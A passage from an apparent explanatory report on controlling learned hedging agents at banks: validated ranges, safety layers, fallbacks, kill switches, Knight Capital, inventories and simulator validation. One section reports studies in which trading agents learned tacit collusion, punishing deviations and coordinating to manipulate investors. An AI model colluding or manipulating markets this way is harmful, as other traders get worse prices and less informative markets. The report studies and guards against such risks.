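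An agent's distance from a benchmark hedge is useful for a similar reason. Suppose an agent normally stays within 0.05 units of delta, then moves to 0.30 units away. The move may be sensible, but a validator can investigate it the same afternoon, before the position has had time to lose much money.

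## How can an agent be kept within the conditions it was validated for?

An early warning helps only if a person or a program can act on it before the agent's next trade. The 2011 guidance (FDIC copy) describes most of what a bank needs for this. It warns that a bank can use a model outside the environment it was designed for, either deliberately, by applying it to new products or markets, or inadvertently, because market conditions change. If a model works well only for certain inputs or market conditions, staff should watch for when those constraints are "approached or exceeded". Internal audit should check how the bank sets and monitors its limits.

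The Federal Reserve's 2026 text deals mainly with the deliberate case. It warns that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty and risk, and describes reviewing the existing controls as sound practice. It also lists market conditions among the changes that monitoring should consider, but it no longer mentions watching for a model approaching its limits. The inadvertent case is probably more dangerous for a hedging agent. In the running example, the market would have crashed while the agent was already in use, without anyone at the bank deciding to use it in a crash.

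### From a written restriction to a check

A program cannot enforce a restriction such as "for use in normal market conditions", so the bank first has to define the validated range (the conditions for which it has evidence that the agent works) in terms a computer can measure. In the running example, the restriction might limit the agent to S&P 500 options with up to three months to expiry, cap the number of options sold, and require the VIX (the index of expected share volatility) to be no higher than 48.

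A separate program checks each validated condition before every order, using fresh data. If a price is missing or an hour old, the program should treat the agent as outside its range, because it can't confirm that the agent is inside it. Control staff should keep the limits in a file that the agent's developers cannot edit. If the agent trades every few seconds, the program has to stop an order that fails a check first and tell the trader afterwards.

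The range should also include conditions the agent does not observe. An agent trained with trading costs of 0.01% may have no input for costs, so it will keep trading at the same pace when costs triple.

### Three ways to draw the range

The simplest method gives each input a minimum and a maximum. It is easy to explain and audit, but it works badly with many inputs. Suppose an agent has 20 independent inputs, and the bank sets each range to include 99% of past days. The chance that all 20 fall within their ranges on a given day is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The program would raise an alarm on about 45 trading days a year even if the market had not changed, and traders would soon learn to ignore it.

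The bank could widen each range to the lowest and highest values in its 2,500 days of data. That would cut false alarms to about four a year, but the wider ranges would include many combinations of values that never occurred. Implied volatility usually rises when the index falls, so a day on which both fall sharply can be within both ranges yet unlike anything in the training data.

A measure of distance from the training data can catch such days. The usual one is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how the inputs move together. For two inputs *x* and *y*, measured in standard deviations from their averages and with correlation *ρ*, it is

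*d*² = (*x*² − 2*ρxy* + *y*²)/(1 − *ρ*²)

Suppose the correlation between index returns and changes in implied volatility is −0.8. If the index falls by two standard deviations and volatility rises by two, *d* is 2.1, which is ordinary. If both fall by two, *d* is 6.3. With normally distributed inputs, *d* is below 3.03 on 99% of days, so the second day is far outside the range even though neither move is unusual on its own.

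With a single threshold, the bank can choose its rate of false alarms directly. But one extreme input can go undetected when the others are ordinary. With 20 inputs and a threshold that 99% of normal days satisfy, the program would miss about 70% of the days on which one input was four standard deviations from its average. The method also needs reliable estimates of how much each input varies and how each pair moves together. Lucius and colleagues' agent takes in 240 numbers, so the bank would need 28,920 variances and covariances, far too many to estimate well from ten years of daily data.

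The third method compares several trained networks. The bank trains ten agents from different random starts, trades with one of them, and compares the holdings that all ten propose each day. If the proposals range from 0.49 to 0.53 units of the index, the situation is probably similar to those in training, while a range of 0.30 to 0.75 suggests that it isn't. Because the method compares holdings, an unusual input that doesn't affect the hedge raises no alarm. Running ten small networks takes very little compute.

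Agreement among the ten agents is weaker evidence than disagreement, because agents trained in the same simulator share its errors, and networks of the same design may extrapolate to unfamiliar markets in the same way. Training some of the agents in a different simulator would help.

A bank probably needs both hard limits on the three or four inputs that matter most, such as the VIX, and a distance or disagreement measure for the rest.

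### Limits and safety layers

Checking the inputs is not enough, because an agent can also propose a bad trade in a familiar market. The crudest protection is a cap on order size. If the desk normally trades about 100 futures contracts at a time, a cap of 300 would block an order for 5,100 that was calculated without the contract size. A cap on total positions is also necessary, because many small orders can add up to a large mistake.

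A cap on the agent's distance from a textbook hedge is even more useful. If the agent's index holding must stay within 0.10 units of delta, a 600-point fall can cost the desk at most 60 points more per option than the delta hedge would have, before trading costs, whatever the network has learned. The cap restricts the agent, though perhaps only slightly. In Colombi and colleagues' test on real prices, the agent's average holding of the hedging option differed from the practitioner hedge by only 0.07 units.

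A safety layer corrects a proposed trade instead of just blocking it. *Tail-Safe Hedging* (Zhang, 2025) describes one for an agent that hedges S&P 500 and VIX positions. At each step, the agent proposes a trade and an optimisation program finds the closest trade that satisfies a list of rules. The rules include a maximum trade size, a limit on how abruptly trading can change between steps, a band around the target exposure, and a requirement that the trade agree in direction with a set of simpler signals.

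Some limits also have a rule that slows the agent down as it approaches them. If *h* is the distance left before the limit, the next step has to satisfy

next *h* ≥ (1 − *c*) × current *h*

where *c* is between 0 and 1. With *c* at 0.2 and 10 units of borrowing capacity left, the agent can use at most two units in the next step, then 1.6, and so on. Engineers call this a control barrier function. Zhang proves that the agent never crosses the limit as long as the program can find a trade that satisfies every rule, and the market's departure from the layer's own forecast stays below a known bound.

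Zhang tested the method only in synthetic markets. Compared with a baseline that used the optimisation program alone, the full system had smaller losses in the worst 1 to 3% of outcomes and similar results otherwise. The paper shows this in charts but doesn't quantify the improvement. It also reports no violations of the hard limits when the program found a fully compliant trade, but that follows from the design. In a more informative test, Zhang replaced the agent with one trained to improve its average result, with no extra weight on extreme losses. The limits still held, but the worst outcomes did not improve in the same way, so the smaller extreme losses depended on how the agent was trained and not just on the safety layer.

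The guarantee is weakest in a crash, because the proof that a compliant trade will still exist at the next step assumes that the market moves only a little in between. Zhang's layer also narrows the band around the target and tightens the limit on abrupt trading when volatility is extreme, so after a large jump the agent may need a bigger trade than the limit allows to get back inside the band. In that case, the program breaks a rule at a penalty and logs the event.

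The logs would be the easiest part for a bank to adopt. The layer records which rule applied to each correction and how far the correction moved the trade. Zhang suggests treating any broken rule as an incident, and alerting operations staff if the slowest 5% of calculations take more than 20 milliseconds. If the quadratic program fails, the system goes back to the "QP-only" baseline, which, judging by its name, also needs a quadratic program. A bank should choose a fallback that doesn't depend on the part that failed.

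### The running example in March 2020

The bank's simulator learned from data for 2010 to 2019. According to rankings on the data site Macroption, the VIX's highest close in that period was on 8 August 2011, and Cboe's *VIX® Index Attribution of Notable Tail Events* (2025) gives that close as 48. On 16 March 2020, when the S&P 500 fell 12%, the VIX closed at 82.69, still the record in Macroption's data to April 2025. A VIX of 48 corresponds to typical daily moves of about 3%, and 82.69 to about 5.2%.

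A limit of 48 would have worked as an alarm. The VIX closed at 53.90 on 11 March, three trading days before the peak, and was still at 57.06 at the start of April, according to ConvexTrade's *VIX Index in 2020*. But the bank would have to apply the limit to closing values. The VIX had reached intraday values of 53.29 in August 2015 and 50.30 in February 2018, so a program that compared live values with the highest close would have raised alarms on days in the training data.

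The desk's options then depend on whether the agent trades or hedges. A trading agent can sell everything and wait, but a hedging desk still owes its clients the option payoffs, so stopping the agent only freezes the hedge at its current size. Suppose the desk holds 0.51 units of the index against a one-month call with a strike of 5,000. The index falls 12% to 4,400 and volatility rises to 80%. Delta is now about 0.33, so the frozen hedge is 0.18 units too large. The excess alone would gain or lose about 41 points on a typical 5.2% move the next day.

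The natural fallback is the practitioner hedge, which needs no training data from earlier crashes. This hedge ignores trading costs, so the desk should add a no-trade band.

The fallback may not do better than the agent. In Colombi and colleagues' small sample, the agent beat the practitioner hedge mainly in 2020, although its simulator was fitted to 2018 prices. When the market leaves the training range, there is a lack of evidence about how the agent will perform, but the agent may still be right.

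In January 2020, validators could have looked for that evidence by running both the agent and the fallback on option prices from the autumn of 2008, when the VIX closed as high as 80.86. If the agent had done well, they might have extended its validated range to about 80. According to Macroption's figures, only one close in March 2020 was above 80.86. One earlier crisis is weak evidence for extending the range, but it is better than none. If the agent had done badly, the desk would have known to switch to the fallback early.

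### What a sudden switch costs

Switching means trading from the agent's holdings to the fallback's, usually when trading is most expensive. Suppose that for each call sold, the fallback holds 0.20 more three-month options and 0.10 more units of the index than the agent. On a calm day, each option costs about 175 points and half the bid-ask spread is 0.56%, the 2019 average in Colombi and colleagues' sample. In the panic, the option costs about 600 points and half the spread is assumed to be 5%. The index order is 1% of the day's volume, so by the square-root law it moves the price by 0.06% on the calm day and 0.26% in the panic.

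| Trade | Cost on a calm day (points per call sold) | Cost in a panic |
|---|---|---|
| Buy 0.20 three-month options | 0.20 | 6.00 |
| Buy 0.10 units of the index | 0.35 | 1.35 |
| Total | 0.55 | 7.35 |

Switching to the fallback costs 13 times as much in the panic, and more if other banks' agents leave their ranges on the same day. But keeping the agent's holdings could cost more than switching. On a typical day in such a market, the missing index units gain or lose 26 points, and a 10-point rise in the volatility of the three-month options loses the desk about 20 points on the missing options. Paying 7.35 points to switch is reasonable if the fallback is the better hedge, but wasteful if the two are about equally good.

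A gradual switch spreads the cost over time. The bank could reduce the agent's weight linearly from 100% when the VIX is at 35 to zero at 48, with the fallback taking the rest. This is one way to apply the supervisors' word "approached". At the end of February 2020 the VIX closed at 40.11, so the desk would have held 61% agent and 39% fallback, and it would have completed the switch by 11 March.

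The gradual method can make the desk switch hedges repeatedly. The VIX closed at 33.42 on the first trading day of March, so a program following the formula exactly would have returned fully to the agent and then had to switch away again a few days later. A rule that allows the return only after, say, ten days below 35 would avoid this. The cap on the agent's distance from the textbook hedge also helps, because the desk has less to trade at each switch when the two hedges are closer.

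### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because it had no working way to stop a faulty program. The main account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the SEC, the US securities regulator. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

The program was a router called SMARS, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch for turning on Power Peg. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

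On 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders without registering that they were complete. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of stock it had not meant to buy, and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted positions had a limit of $2 million, but no program connected the limit to the router, and Knight accumulated more than 3,000 times that amount. The main monitoring screen did not display limits, so the people watching had to remember them. Knight did have automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group.

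Staff suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router from the market.

The failure is relevant to any fallback, even though no learned model was involved. A classical hedge kept for a crash is also old code that nobody uses day to day, and a change elsewhere in the system can break it without anyone noticing. The bank should run the fallback alongside the agent every afternoon, compare the fallback's output with an independent calculation, and occasionally let it trade. The bank should also rehearse stopping the agent. The stop switch has to cancel outstanding orders as well as block new ones, work without the agent's own software, and leave a named trader in charge of the hedge.

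### Guidance and binding rules

The SEC could penalise Knight, rather than only criticise it, because the firm had violated a rule. Knight paid $12 million in the first case under the market access rule, according to the SEC (2013) press release. The SEC adopted the rule in 2010 for brokers and dealers with direct access to the markets. These firms must have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, orders with an abnormal price or size, and apparent duplicates. They must review the controls at least once a year, and their chief executives must certify compliance. Knight's chief executive had certified only that the firm had "processes" for complying.

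The rule covers part of what the hedging desk does. It applies to the broker that sends the desk's orders for listed options, and that broker may be another company in the same banking group. A different regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, oversees index futures.

The EU's rules on algorithmic trading, in force since 2018 under the MiFID II directive, cover how firms develop their programs in more detail. Firms must test a trading algorithm before they deploy it or change it substantially, and keep the test environment separate from live trading. They must also have a "kill" function that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders. The rules define algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer sets the details of an order with little or no human involvement, so whether they cover a hedging network doesn't depend on whether it is "agentic".

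Neither set of rules covers whether a trade is a good hedge. An agent that buys ten too many futures contracts every afternoon can stay within every order limit until its total position becomes a problem. A kill function cancels orders but leaves the desk's existing positions in place. A bank needs the model validation that the supervisors described in 2011 to find out whether the agent's strategy suits the market it is trading in. US banks can now neglect that validation without automatic criticism.

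The OCC's November 2026 framework for examiners describes sensible controls for a hedging agent, but all of them are optional. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, a bank may document before deployment what a system is and is not designed to do, which actions it can take, and when its use may require human review or suspension. For more autonomous systems, the bank may also test how it would detect and contain a failure and carry on with a fallback process. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance. In the United States, a broker must be able to block an order that is too large, but the bank whose agent sent the order has no comparable duty to stop the agent when it leaves its validated range.

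## What should the inventory record, and what can it not show?

A limit or a validation result applies to one version of an agent, so the bank has to know which version is trading and what went into it. The FDIC's copy of the 2011 guidance suggests about a dozen items for each inventory entry, though the level of detail can vary. It also recommends making one party responsible for the whole inventory. An entry for the agent in the running example might look like this in January 2020.

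| Suggested item | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose and products | Hedge the S&P 500 options the desk has sold |
| Expected use | Propose trades each afternoon for a trader to approve |
| Restrictions | Options with up to three months to expiry; VIX no higher than 48 |
| Inputs and components | Index level, option prices, time to expiry, current holdings; simulator S-3 |
| Outputs | Futures and options to hold overnight |
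| Condition and last update | Working as intended; weights fixed on 10 January |
| Exceptions to policy | No test yet of trading costs in a falling market; due by 31 March |
| Responsible staff | Names of the owner, developer and validator |
| Validation dates | Completed 24 January; next due 30 June |
| Expected to remain valid until | 31 December, or the next retraining if earlier |

The supervisors suggested listing a model's underlying components, which may include other models. But the simulator is not part of the finished agent, so someone who takes this suggestion literally could leave it out of the agent's inventory entry.

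### Six linked records

The parts of a trained agent also change at different times. The supervisors wanted a separate, cross-referenced entry for any variation of a model that needs its own validation, and a bank can do the same for the agent's parts.

| Record | Main contents | Links to |
|---|---|---|
| Data set D-1 | Daily index and option prices, 2010–2019; source; cleaning rules; no crash as fast as 2008 | |
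| Simulator S-3 | Weights, code, random start, test results; ignores price impact | D-1 |
| Objective O-2 | Expected shortfall over the worst 1% of outcomes; assumed trading costs | |
| Agent A-7 | Weights, random start, training log, validation report | S-3, O-2, and every simulator used to test it |
| Execution code E-4 | Contract sizes, treatment of missing prices, order routing | A-7 |
| Limits L-5 | VIX limit, maximum distance from delta, fallback hedge | A-7, E-4, and the data behind each limit |

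Each record needs a unique version number and a fingerprint, a short string of characters calculated from the file that changes if the file changes. Comparing fingerprints across Knight Capital's eight servers before the market opened would have revealed the one with the old code.

### A fault in one simulator

Suppose validators find that volatility in S-3 returns to normal within two days of a crash, which is much too fast. Six of the bank's agents depend on S-3 in some way.

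| Agent | Connection to S-3 | First response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trained in S-3; hedges a large book | Move to the fallback hedge |
| 2 | Trained in S-3; hedges a small book | Cap its positions and retest it |
| 3 | Trained in a Heston market but tested in S-3 | Repeat the test in another simulator |
| 4 | Started from agent 1's weights, then trained further in S-4 | Test it for the same fault |
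| 5 | Trained elsewhere, but its alarm threshold comes from S-3 paths | Recalculate the threshold |
| 6 | Trained in S-3 and retired, but still the emergency fallback for agent 2 | Choose another fallback |

A program can find all six in seconds by listing every record that links to S-3, then every record that links to those, and so on until it finds nothing new. If the inventory recorded only where each agent was trained from scratch, the search would find just agents 1, 2 and 6.

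A search of the inventory shows which agents to check for a fault, but not how badly the fault affects them. The search also depends on developers having recorded every link, including links to failed experiments whose weights somebody later reused. The bank could test the search by inventing a fault every few months and timing how long staff take to identify the affected agents.

### Weekly retraining

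In 2011, the supervisors wanted a model validated before a bank used it if its structure or technique had changed materially. For adjustments and recalibration, they asked only for a conservative approach and an independent review. Refitting the simulator to new data and retraining the agent doesn't change the structure or technique, so it looks like recalibration even if the new agent trades quite differently. For an agent, a change in behaviour is a better test of whether an update is material.

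A bank that refits one simulator every week and retrains six agents in it produces 52 simulators and 312 agents a year, far too many to validate fully. Each refit also adds little information, because with a ten-year window it replaces only five of about 2,500 days. At 20% volatility, this typically moves the estimated annual drift by 0.4 percentage points, almost all of it noise. The agent with nothing to hedge in the earlier drift example would still change its holding by 0.05 units of the index in response. So the simplest rule is to retrain less often.

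If the bank has a good reason to retrain often, validators can approve the procedure instead of each result:

1. Developers fix the data source, network design, objective, assumed costs and number of random starts. Changing any of these requires a new validation.
2. After each refit, a program checks the simulator for riskless profit and runs the empty-portfolio test.
3. The program compares the new agent's holdings with the previous version's in 500 fixed market states, including crashes. The average difference must be at most 0.02 units of the index, and no single difference may exceed 0.10.
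4. The program also compares the new agent with the last fully validated version, using a limit of 0.05 on the average difference. If any check fails, the previous version keeps trading until a validator has reviewed the new one.

Without the fourth step, weekly changes of 0.02 in the same direction could add up to 1.04 units in a year, about twice the delta of the one-month call.

The supervisors gave this approach some support by asking internal audit to test whether staff follow documented procedures for updating models. According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC's examiner framework, a bank may reassess a use of AI when material changes occur, and its inventory may link permitted uses to provenance and monitoring.

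An agent that behaves well in the 500 test states can still behave badly in others, especially if its developers know the test states. Random starts alone may also change the holdings by more than 0.02, so the bank should measure that variation before setting the limit. The most serious problem is that the limits block large changes even when they are needed. In late March 2020, the program would probably have rejected an agent retrained on the crash and kept the one trained before it. A validator has to be available to review such a rejection within a day.

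### Simulators and networks from vendors

A bank that buys a simulator, or builds on a network someone else has pretrained, may be unable to fill in half of these records. In 2026, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies acknowledged that vendors may withhold code, data or methods. Under the 2011 text, which is more practical, banks should obtain information about the development data, document their own customisation, and rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking when they cannot see the code. The 2011 text also calls for vendors to monitor their products and disclose the results to clients.

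Many of the simulator tests need only generated paths, so a bank can also run them on a vendor's product. Tests on held-out data are the exception, because they need prices that the vendor did not use in training. If the vendor trained its network on prices up to 2023, good results for March 2020 prove very little. Unless the vendor discloses its training dates, the bank can rely only on prices from after it received the network, which gives it about 250 trading days of evidence after a year.

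A vendor that hosts the simulator can also change it without telling the bank. To detect this, the bank can submit the same starting state and random numbers every morning and compare the paths. If the vendor doesn't let customers set the random numbers, the bank has to compare averages over many paths, and a small change may go unnoticed.

A bank can easily neglect to plan for losing the simulator's vendor, because a trained agent works without the simulator. The bank may not notice a problem until it needs to retrain the agent or investigate a loss. The contract should therefore give the bank access to old versions of the simulator and the right to keep a large set of generated paths.

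Supervisors have started asking about the origins of AI models. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that US regulators have asked banks whether they use Chinese-developed technology. A bank that bought its simulator can answer only if the vendor discloses which pretrained networks the simulator is built on.

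### Shared errors inside one bank

The links in the inventory can reveal many of the shared data, assumptions and methods that add to a bank's aggregate risk. Suppose that errors in each of six agents cause gains or losses with a standard deviation of $10 million in a crash. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two agents' errors, the standard deviation of the total is

$10 million × √(6 + 30*ρ*)

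This gives about $24 million if the six agents' errors are unrelated, $46 million if their correlation is 0.5, and $60 million if all six make the same mistake. A bank that validates each agent separately could easily assume $24 million when $60 million is more accurate.

Shared limits can also cause trouble. If all six agents have a VIX limit of 48, they will all switch to their fallback hedges on the same day. The bank would see this in the inventory in advance and could stagger the limits.

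The inventory contains only what people have written down. Two vendors' simulators look unrelated there even if both learned from the same decade of S&P 500 prices. Validators should therefore also run all six agents through the same simulated crash and add up their orders. The OCC's framework says it does not imply a requirement to aggregate AI risk, although Morrison Foerster's summary lists concentrations among the things internal reports may include.

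### Agents at different banks

Nobody appears to keep a similar record across banks. Examiners can look at one bank's inventory at a time, but they may miss that two banks use the same vendor's simulator if the banks list it under different names.

The agents' combined effect on prices could be large even if every agent passes its own tests. Suppose ten banks each sell index futures worth 1% of a day's volume. Under the square-root law, one such order moves the price by about 0.06% on an ordinary day. If all ten sell together and the law holds for their combined order, the price moves by 0.20%, more than three times the impact each bank would have assumed.

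Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported in April that the Bank of England is running simulations that focus on herding. In June its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, said that trading agents could amplify volatility if they react in unison (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). The Bank is studying this risk with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank, including whether authorities need market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches, according to Now Finance's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026).

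In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined what happens when many agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The same month, Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr raised the problem of traders relying on a few AI models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

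These are warnings about what could happen, not measurements. Older technology provides some historical support for them. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) cites research finding that high-frequency traders amplified the Flash Crash of May 2010 but did not trigger it.

*Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Zheng, 2026) suggests that the training objective matters as well as the data. Zheng trained three types of agent in the same environment, each with a different reward, and ran a pilot on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. Agents rewarded for following the herd had the most frequent but shortest episodes of stress, while manipulators had the fewest but most persistent. This is a reason to record the objective separately, but a pilot on three cryptocurrencies provides little evidence about banks' options desks.

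It is also unclear whether learned agents would make banks trade more alike than they do now. Banks that hedge sold options with Black-Scholes already sell futures when the index falls and buy them when it rises. Agents might trade less alike than that if they were trained on different data, or more alike if they came from one vendor. Supervisors could find out, without seeing anyone's code, by giving every large bank the same simulated crash and comparing the orders the banks' agents propose.

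### Can trading agents learn to collude?

Agents can also benefit from one another's behaviour without sharing data or a vendor. The most detailed evidence comes from *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), which puts two learning speculators in a simulated market with random traders, investors who ignore short-term news, and a market maker who sets the price. Both speculators know what the asset is worth, but the more heavily they trade on that knowledge, the more the price moves against them both.

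Each speculator uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for every trade in every situation. After a trade, it updates the corresponding entry:

new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate in the next situation)

The speculators could not communicate and were not programmed to cooperate, but they still learned to hold back when there was little random trading. Over 1,000 sessions, they averaged about 0.75 on a scale from 0 for competitive profits to 1 for a perfect cartel. Their profits were only about 10% above the competitive level, and a perfect cartel of two would have earned only about 12.5% above it.

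The researchers then disturbed the price. A very small disturbance had no effect on average. After larger ones, both speculators traded aggressively in the next round and less aggressively in the one after, as a cartel might to punish a member for cheating. When the researchers removed the previous price from the speculators' inputs, the collusion disappeared, which is strong evidence that the speculators were using the price to monitor each other.

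When there was a lot of random trading, collusion had a different cause. If a large trade happened to lose money, the algorithm estimated its value so low that it rarely tried that trade again. It repeated trades that looked good, so it eventually corrected estimates that were too high. As a result, both speculators traded too cautiously, which kept their joint profits high. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". Under both mechanisms, collusion made the market less liquid and prices less informative, and it weakened as the number of speculators grew.

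Other work supports this. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) cites a study in which competing market makers trained by deep reinforcement learning settled on spreads above the competitive level. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes follow-up research by Dou and Goldstein in which informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise.

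In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects that collusion requires agreement or intent. This matters for the law, and Dou and colleagues themselves note that antitrust enforcers look for communication or shared intent. But it makes little difference to the other traders, who get worse prices either way.

A better reason for doubt is that the speculators needed about 20 million to 50 billion rounds, which would take between 3.4 and about 8,500 years at one round per second during US market hours. Training in a simulator removes much of this obstacle, since one full experiment took at most six hours on 400 processor cores. Newer algorithms also learn faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) found that they could reach collusive prices within 50,000 rounds, and that in 36% of simulations the learned punishments made it unprofitable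 to undercut a rival for one round. But Frick studied two identical firms setting product prices with predictable demand, which is much simpler than a financial market.

Differences between agents may also prevent collusion. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes an experiment in which a faster-learning algorithm exploited a slower one instead of colluding with it. Agents that banks build themselves would presumably differ in such ways, while agents bought from the same vendor might not.

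The risk of learned collusion is small for the hedging agent in the running example, because prices in its simulator do not respond to its trades and it has no rivals to learn from. Deep hedging also directly calculates how to improve each trade, so it does not abandon a trade after a few unlucky trials. The risk is greater for trading agents that learn together in a simulator whose prices respond to their trades. A bank that trains agents this way should record which ones learned together and test each against unfamiliar opponents before approving it.

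## How does finance differ from other fields that use learned simulators?

Developers of robots and self-driving cars use learned simulators as a bank would, to train control programs and test them before real use. They can check a simulator against reality in a way banks can't, because a robot can attempt the same task from the same starting position 50 times. But their worst failures, unlike a bad hedge, can injure or kill people.

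### Simulated robots and roads

The program that controls a robot or a car is usually called a policy. To test a policy, developers give a world model the first images from the robot's cameras. The policy chooses a movement, the world model generates what the cameras would show next, and the policy chooses again. A person or another AI model then judges from the generated video whether the robot completed the task.

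In February, Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in US cities, introduced a world model built on Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model, Genie 3. Waymo's model generates camera images and readings from lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. Engineers can change the route of a recorded drive to see what would have happened, or create events that Waymo's cars rarely meet, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. The announcement gives many examples but no figures comparing simulated drives with real ones.

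By August, Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a driver, and tens of billions in simulation, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The company considers replays of recorded traffic insufficient because the other cars don't react when its own car brakes or swerves. Replays of market data similarly omit market impact, the effect of an agent's own trades on prices. Each car also has a separate safety system that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it.

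### Do simulated results match real ones?

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most thorough comparison with real robots. It reports tests of eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, both on real robots and in a world model based on Google's Veo video generator. The world model ranked the versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low.

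The researchers then altered the scenes, for example by adding soft toys or an unfamiliar object to pick up, and recreated them with real props. The world model correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would cause the best policy the most trouble. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86, but across only four kinds of change. The study used more than 1,600 real trials. Each simulated episode lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

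*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared a world model with RoboArena, a public ranking of policies based on trials with real robots. The researchers started 4,186 simulated runs from the opening images of real trials, and an AI model scored each run from 0 to 5. Across eight policies, the average scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the real ranking's scores. Even with so few policies, the true correlation is unlikely to be below 0.9. When the researchers edited the opening images to show places such as a spacecraft or a mine tunnel, the correlation with the same ranking was 0.970. The same policies did best in both settings, but this is no evidence that any of them would work in a mine.

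*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) compared a driving planner's decisions on real camera images with its decisions on simulated versions of them. The planner made the same stop-or-go decision on 99.0% of frames. But it makes a new plan about every half second, so a 1% disagreement rate could mean one different decision a minute.

The rankings in these robot studies are more reliable than the success rates. Veo's predictions were too low, while *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports simulated scores that were slightly too high on four tasks. That study used only 20 starting positions per task, and a measured success rate of 50% over 20 trials is compatible with a true rate from 27% to 73%. *GroundedDream* (2026) compared two world models with a conventional simulator and found that the world models overestimated weak policies the most. The paper explains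 that a world model trained mostly on successful demonstrations can overestimate a policy that departs from them. A market simulator trained on a calm decade could have a similar fault.

A learned simulator can also rank policies well but misrepresent how they fail. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used five policies to compare seven world models with a conventional simulator. Success rates in the best world model had an average correlation of 0.597 with those in the simulator, compared with 0.942 when the researchers ran the simulator again. The same world model's correlation was 0.052 for the stage of the task at which policies failed.

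They also selected 60 pairs of similar conditions between which a policy's success rate dropped sharply. In 95% of comparisons, the world models underestimated the drop. In one case, turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut the success rate from 100% to zero, but four of the seven world models predicted an improvement. A developer who used such a world model to set a validated range would probably make the range too wide.

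Realistic images are a poor guide to a simulator's quality. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 2,989 recordings of real robots and found that responding faithfully to long sequences of actions mattered more than short-term visual realism. Realism was also a poor guide in Nigmatulin and colleagues' test of order-book simulators.

### Testing a policy and training one

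The policies tested by Choromanski and by Jeon had not learned in the simulators that scored them, so they had no chance to learn to exploit those simulators' errors. High agreement therefore supports using a world model to compare finished policies, but is much weaker evidence for training new ones in it. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, likewise warns that a world model may be good enough for ranking policies over short runs and still be unsafe for training them without supervision. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that even for ranking, agreement depends on the policies tested, because a new policy may reach situations that the earlier ones never did.

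*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) trained the same starting policies in two world models and then tested them on four tasks with real robots. Training in the first model brought no improvement, or a decline, on two of the tasks. Training in the second helped on all four and produced final success rates 12 to 24 percentage points higher than training in the first. Each rate comes from only 25 trials, so the difference between two rates has a standard error of up to 14 points, and no single difference is conclusive, although all four favor the second model.

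### Engineering standards for simulations

Engineers relied on simulations long before world models existed, and some of their standards are more specific than the bank guidance. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), first issued in 2008, has 43 mandatory requirements and grades evidence from 0 (insufficient) to 4, according to Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*. For validation, a 4 means all of a simulation's outputs compare well with data from the real system across its full range of operation. According to the engineering company ESRD, engineers report separate assessments of a simulation's capability and its results. They need both because a well-built simulation can still give poor support for a particular conclusion. NASA's revised handbook (2026) adds guidance on applying the standard to AI models.

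Neither the 2011 nor the 2026 bank guidance calls for validators to grade their evidence this way. On a similar scale, the simulator in the running example might get a 3 for calm markets, a 1 for crashes and, because it ignores price impact, a 0 for large orders. A desk would learn much more from these grades than from the word "validated". The simulator could not get a 4 for crashes in general, since nobody has data on a crash worse than any on record.

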